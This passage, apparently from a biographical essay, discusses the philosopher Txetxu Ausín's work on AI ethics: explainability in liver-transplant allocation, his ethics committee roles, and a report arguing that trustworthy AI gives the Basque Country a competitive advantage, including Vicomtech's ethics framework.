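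Rueda and colleagues agree that accuracy is vital for getting the most benefit from limited resources, but they hold that justice also depends on how a decision is made. They draw on Norman Daniels's account of fair rationing, which requires institutions to publish their reasons and allow people to contest decisions. If nobody can explain a system, it is hard to check whether it has used irrelevant characteristics or to determine who is responsible for a mistake.

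Their example is the allocation of livers for transplant. For two decades, most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting. A score called MELD estimates this risk from creatinine, bilirubin and a measure of blood clotting. It leaves out the donor, and this omission matters more now that surgeons also use livers in poorer condition. A patient with a good prognosis may get a poor liver and need another transplant, and a good liver may go to someone who dies while it is still working.

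The United Kingdom therefore introduced a system with 28 variables, seven about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to match each liver with a patient in whom it should last. The system does not use AI, and each variable has a linear relationship with the result, so doctors can see how much each one counts. Even so, Rueda and colleagues note that 28 variables are harder to explain than three. Explainability, which Ausín lists among the new elements of AI ethics, was already becoming a problem without AI.

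Neural networks also detect non-linear relationships and predict more accurately how well a donor and recipient will match, but their users cannot tell how much each variable contributed. Programmers can leave out a patient's gender, ethnicity, occupation and place of residence, but combinations of clinical variables may still carry the same information. A patient could then miss out on a liver transplant partly because of where they live, without anyone knowing.

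The comparison with lithium breaks down here. A doctor prescribes lithium for the patient's own benefit, whereas a patient who is refused a liver loses it to someone else and can reasonably ask why. But a hospital could answer without explaining the model's inner workings. It could say that it gives livers to the patients in whom they should last longest, that the model predicts this better than the alternatives, and that tests have found no unfair differences between groups. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, includes a similar rebuttal, according to which justice in healthcare has always required good reasons and a chance to challenge decisions, but never full transparency about how medical tools work.

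Rueda and colleagues come close to accepting this. They call explainability "indispensable" to fair procedure, yet they allow hospitals to use unexplainable systems in some circumstances. They say people should still make the final decision, and the hospital should explain why it adopted the system and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. It should also consider the alternatives, the economic costs and the environmental impact. They think opacity matters less when there is enough for everyone, for example when three livers are available for three compatible patients. In the long run they want systems that are both accurate and explainable, and they cite medical applications that have already achieved satisfactory levels of both.

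They also recommend monitoring public opinion, though the evidence they cite does not favour their position. In one study, people valued both accuracy and explainability but tended to choose accuracy when scarce treatments were at stake. Most members of citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, although they preferred explainability in criminal justice.

There is still a case for explainability, but it is weaker. Tests on groups can reveal that a system disadvantages women or poorer patients, but only an explanation of an individual result might show whether the system ranked that patient on irrelevant grounds. Explainability is therefore a valuable safeguard, especially when a patient has more to lose. A hospital could still be justified in giving up some of it if a more accurate system would save enough lives.

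## Ethics committees, the institute's directorship and advice on AI policy

Ausín has also served on committees on the ethical conduct of officials and scientists. He was an independent member of the Basque Government's Public Ethics Commission from 2017 to 2021, according to his curriculum vitae (Ausín Díez, 2023). The commission supervises a 2013 code of conduct for people who hold public office in the Basque administration and its public sector.

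In its report on 2025, the Comisión de Ética Pública explains that it decides whether an official's conduct fits the code and leaves questions of legality to other authorities. It publishes its decisions without names and can make recommendations to the government. Local politicians are outside its remit. In 2019, during Ausín's term, the commission rejected a complaint about a town council's home-help service because the Basque Government had appointed none of the people involved.

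The commission has four voting members: the minister for public administration (chair), the deputy minister for public employment, and two independent members with expertise in ethics, law or governance. The independent members therefore cannot outvote the government whose officials they are judging. All the commission's decisions up to 2025 were unanimous, which may mean that the cases were clear or that the independent members made little difference.

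In 2019 Ausín also became president of the Red Española de Filosofía (REF), after María José Guerra resigned to join the government of the Canary Islands. The REF tries to bring together and coordinate Spain's philosophers. Its members include the conference of philosophy deans, the IFS and more than fifty associations. The pandemic disrupted his presidency. In the REF's *Carta del Presidente de la REF* (2020), he wrote to members on the day their third international congress should have opened in Granada, and asked for candidates for a new board. According to his curriculum vitae, his presidency ended in 2021. The third congress took place in Salamanca in October 2024, and its programme (REF, 2024) lists Concha Roldán, also of the IFS, as president.

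Ausín also became a trustee of a Basque foundation for ethics in 2018 and joined the ethics committee of Unibasq, the quality agency for Basque universities, in 2020. In May 2020 he was also Academics Stand Against Poverty's vice-president for research in Spain, a role close to his work on the right to food.

From 2022 he chaired the CSIC's Ethics Committee. On 5 September 2025, the Institute for Neurosciences (IN CSIC-UMH) announced his successor, Juan Manuel Galcerán Sáez, a biochemist there (*Juan Manuel Galcerán Sáez, new Chair of the CSIC Ethics Committee*, 2025). The committee advises the CSIC's presidency and governing board and evaluates the ethics of the council's research. One subcommittee reviews procedures in the life sciences. Another handles disputes that staff raise about their research and breaches of good scientific practice. Some members come from outside the CSIC, but the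 committee answers to the institution whose research it examines. The OECD report that Ausín endorsed in 2016 identified this arrangement as a weakness of ethics review bodies.

He became director of the IFS after February 2023, when his curriculum vitae did not yet include the post. The programme for the AEEFP's *Jornada de Ética y Filosofía Política* (2026), a meeting of Spanish specialists in ethics and political philosophy on 12 February, lists him as director and as one of the two people opening the day. Two of his IFS colleagues were due to speak about AI, Jon Rueda (lead author of the article on liver transplants) on using generative AI in philosophical research and Astrid Wagner on thinking, feeling and living together among algorithms.

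### A lecture on affection and mourning

Ausín's lecture *Conferencia inaugural. La transformación de los afectos por la inteligencia artificial* (2025) opened the eighth Congress on Bioethics and Research Ethics. It was about how AI is transforming affection, and its subtitle lists ethics, intimacy and mourning as themes.

He came to the subject after several years of work on loneliness and care. He and Melania Moscoso edited *Soledades* (2021), a collection on forms of loneliness, to which he contributed a chapter on loneliness and health. He also lists a 2021 conference paper with Belén Liedo on the social causes of unwanted loneliness, subtitled "loneliness is political". In 2022 he and Liedo published an article that draws on the pandemic to discuss how far technology should take over care.

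### Ethics as part of competitiveness

Ausín's advice on AI policy has come partly through Globernance, which brings together researchers from several institutions for projects that involve the people they study. In October 2025, Globernance helped the Basque Research and Technology Alliance (BRTA), a group of 17 research centres with 2,405 client companies, organise a conference on training for competitive and ethical AI. Ausín spoke there with Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, who also took part in the robotics projects and works with Globernance.

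Their account of the conference, *Euskadi ante la responsabilidad de crear tecnología confiable* (The Basque Country and the Responsibility to Create Trustworthy Technology), appeared in January 2026 in a Basque Government series. Astobiza and Ausín (2026) argue that ethics helps make a company or region competitive, and reject the common view that it slows innovation down. Developers who hide how their models work, or leave biases unchecked, end up with lawsuits, boycotts and a loss of trust. A company whose products can pass an audit avoids these problems and gains a selling point. They suggest that an "ethical AI" seal could matter to customers as much as an ISO quality certificate.

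They place this argument in a contrast between three models of AI development:

| Model | What drives it | Basis of trust | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Venture capital and a few very large companies | Corporate reputation | Companies pass risks on to others and largely police themselves |
| China | Central state planning | Obedience to institutions | Ethics legitimises power without limiting it |
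| Europe | Rules and shared standards | Regulation and public deliberation | Less capital and dependence on foreign infrastructure |

Astobiza and Ausín support the EU's AI Act as part of a strategy of "digital sovereignty" based on trust, but they argue that regulation causes paralysis without investment, and that investment causes distrust without regulation. They draw on 2024 reports by two former Italian prime ministers. Mario Draghi called for public and private investment in European computing infrastructure, and Enrico Letta wanted knowledge, data and research to move freely across the single market.

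The argument is weakest where it moves from Europe's rules to a Basque advantage. The AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, so compliance alone gives a Basque company no advantage over them in its home market. It would also have to offer something else that customers want.

The authors want the Basque Country to specialise by applying AI in industries where the region is already strong and where reliability is worth paying for. They give advanced welding controllers as an example. They do not expect the region to build the most powerful AI. Other possibilities they list include manufacturing, personalised healthcare, language technology and farming. In energy, health or transport, where failures are unacceptable, they expect ethics to become a technical standard.

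This is the most convincing part of the case, because a factory or hospital has the expertise to test a product and a strong reason to avoid failures. But the commercial argument for ethics works best for the qualities that the buyer values, and it gives little protection to people who are affected by a system but don't buy it. A manufacturer will pay for a welding controller that doesn't fail, but it may also prefer software that monitors its workers closely, in which case privacy makes the product harder to sell.

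The report mostly covers commercial and institutional uses of AI, with little on the risks of much more advanced systems. It does describe a talk by Daniel Innerarity, a philosopher at Globernance, who wanted to replace the images of a machine rebellion and of humans retaking control with the idea that humans and machines evolve together. Astobiza and Ausín treat this as a useful framework. But a different metaphor does not settle the practical question of whether people can correct or stop a particular system.

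### Whether trust wins customers

Astobiza and Ausín say that empirical evidence will support the idea that trust is a competitive advantage. Their main evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Van Lange, who reported in 2015 that genetic differences explain only about 5% of the variation between people in generalised trust, meaning trust in other people in general. Astobiza and Ausín conclude that culture and experience shape trust, so a society can build public trust in AI through good experiences of using it, shared rules, and signals such as audits and certificates.

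However, low heritability does not mean that trust is easy to build. A person's native language is not genetic, but no certificate will change it. The research is also about trust between people, which depends largely on what we think others intend, while trust in an AI system depends more on how well it works and who controls it. The findings may apply to trust in the companies and public bodies behind a system, since people run them, but the authors offer no study that tests this.

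Even if public trust is easy to build, the report has no sales or adoption figures showing that customers choose AI products because they are more trustworthy. Its closest evidence is a comparison with online marketplaces, where buyers pay more to sellers with good reputations. This supports the report's proposal for public catalogues of AI systems with comparable records of audits, incidents and maintenance. But marketplace buyers are often comparing similar goods, and they mostly want to know whether the seller will deliver. Buyers may care much less whether an AI model is fair to other people.

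The authors observe that people accept Meta's and Google's terms without reading them, yet hesitate to install an open-source app that a local company has made for the government, which makes the problem worse. As they put it, we trust what exploits us more than what protects us. They attribute this to the big platforms' familiarity and the sense that people can't avoid them. If that is right, companies can win customers through size and habit, whether or not they deserve trust. This is also a difficulty for the claim in Ausín's 2021 article on AI ethics that adoption depends on ethics.

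The authors want to close this gap with published audits, comparisons with less ethical products and consistent communication. They could test the idea by offering buyers similar systems with and without an independent audit, then recording which systems buyers choose and at what price. Until then, the commercial advantage is a reasonable hypothesis for some specialised markets but doubtful for consumer technology.

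### Three levels of trust

The report is more useful on what makes a system worth trusting. Astobiza and Ausín distinguish three levels, each with its own practical requirements.

Inductive trust comes from repeated use. People start to rely on a system when it behaves as they expect, and explanations help them form those expectations. Explanations matter again when something goes wrong, because a few visible errors can outweigh hundreds of successes. The authors therefore want developers to keep records from which someone can reconstruct how a system got from the data to a decision.

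Social trust depends on reputation and incentives. Users need to see a system's history, compare it with alternatives and be able to switch. Reputations need protection from manipulation. When a system causes harm, an apology should place a burden on the provider, such as a compensation fund or a duty to put things right. Otherwise it gives people no reason to cooperate again.

Moral trust is trust in the institutions, rules and professions around the machine. It lets people rely on a system without understanding it, much as patients rely on medical licensing. The authors set strict requirements for it. A machine must identify itself as a machine, and someone must be legally responsible for it. Explanations must not hide relevant information. Developers must archive code and data so that others can repeat a decision, and independent auditors must check the system.

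The strict requirements at the moral level protect the other two levels. After a failure, a provider has a motive to give a reassuring explanation, which can restore confidence even if it is misleading. An auditor with access to the archived code and data could check that explanation. Explainability also has a clearer purpose here than in the article on liver transplants, because someone has to be able to find out what happened when a model fails.

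### Fair procedures before sanctions

The authors also advise on the order of reforms. Public bodies should first listen to the people affected, publish their criteria and explain technical decisions in plain language, and should leave incentives and sanctions until last. They should base pilot projects in hospitals, neighbourhoods or cooperatives, where people know each other and reputations count. They should also be specific about what a project protects, for example by promising "verifiable clinical traceability" rather than "digitalising healthcare".

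There are two reasons for this order. In a 2013 review, the psychologists Parks, Joireman and Van Lange reported that the chance to punish people who do not contribute to a common good greatly increases contributions in high-trust societies but is largely ineffective in low-trust ones. Rewards and fines can also lead people who had cooperated because it was right to treat cooperation as a transaction.

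This is good advice for a hospital that wants patients to share their data, but it applies less well to regulating companies. The research on punishment is about people punishing each other, whereas an AI regulator is a public authority that fines a business. A company that sells an unsafe product to save money already treats safety as a transaction, so a fine has little moral motivation to damage. And when people have good reason to distrust a company, waiting for trust to grow before tightening controls would leave them without protection when they most need it.

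The authors' requirements do not fit a strict sequence either. A compensation fund has to exist before a system harms anyone, and independent audits are supposed to create trust in the first place. They also list avoiding sanctions among the benefits of ethics for companies, which assumes that sanctions already exist. It would be more consistent to introduce fair procedures and enforceable rules together, and to rely on persuasion mainly where cooperation is voluntary.

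### The framework at Vicomtech

Astobiza and Ausín use the technology research centre Vicomtech to show that ethics can become routine. Vicomtech puts each project through an ethics questionnaire and classifies its risk as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal. An ethics committee with internal and external members then reviews the project. Riskier projects need safeguards for transparency and privacy and against bias. In Starlight, an EU project on AI for public security, Vicomtech's researchers used software engineering methods to record successive versions of their models and document how the models behaved.

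The centre has since revised its wider framework, which combines a code of ethics, a code of conduct and organisational policy. Three further tools go with it:

- **An ethics officer** would be a specialist in the ethics of technology with responsibility for integrity.
- **An ethical red team** would "attack" projects on moral grounds before launch, as security testers attack software to find its weaknesses.
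- **Model cards** are standard information sheets that accompany each product and describe its design, purpose, risks, impact and sustainability.

The first two were still proposals when the report appeared. The red team is the most promising of the three because its members' job would be to find objections, whereas a committee that reviews colleagues' projects can easily end up helping them get approved.

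Astobiza and Ausín disclose that they helped to redesign this framework through Globernance, so they are assessing their own work. They write that researchers see the ethics process as an aid to productivity and that clients see it as a guarantee of reliability, but they cite no survey of either group. They also fault OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for relying on self-regulation, while praising Vicomtech for building its ethics system internally. Vicomtech's committee differs in having external members, but how much they matter depends on whether they can stop a project.

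The authors anticipate the charge that all this is "ethicswashing". They accept that ethics has often been decoration in discussions of technology, but reply that the crisis of trust in digital platforms has shown how damaging its absence is. This reply is weak, because users and the public suffer much of that damage while the platforms keep their customers. It also doesn't show that any particular ethics programme is sincere. Ausín raised that concern in 2021, when he accused large technology companies of using ethics as an alibi.

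Their better reply is that Vicomtech's process determines which projects the centre accepts, redesigns or drops. The process would be more than decoration if it did this regularly, but the report gives no examples of projects that Vicomtech dropped on ethical grounds and no figures for how many it redesigned. Publishing those figures would fit the transparency the authors ask of everyone else.
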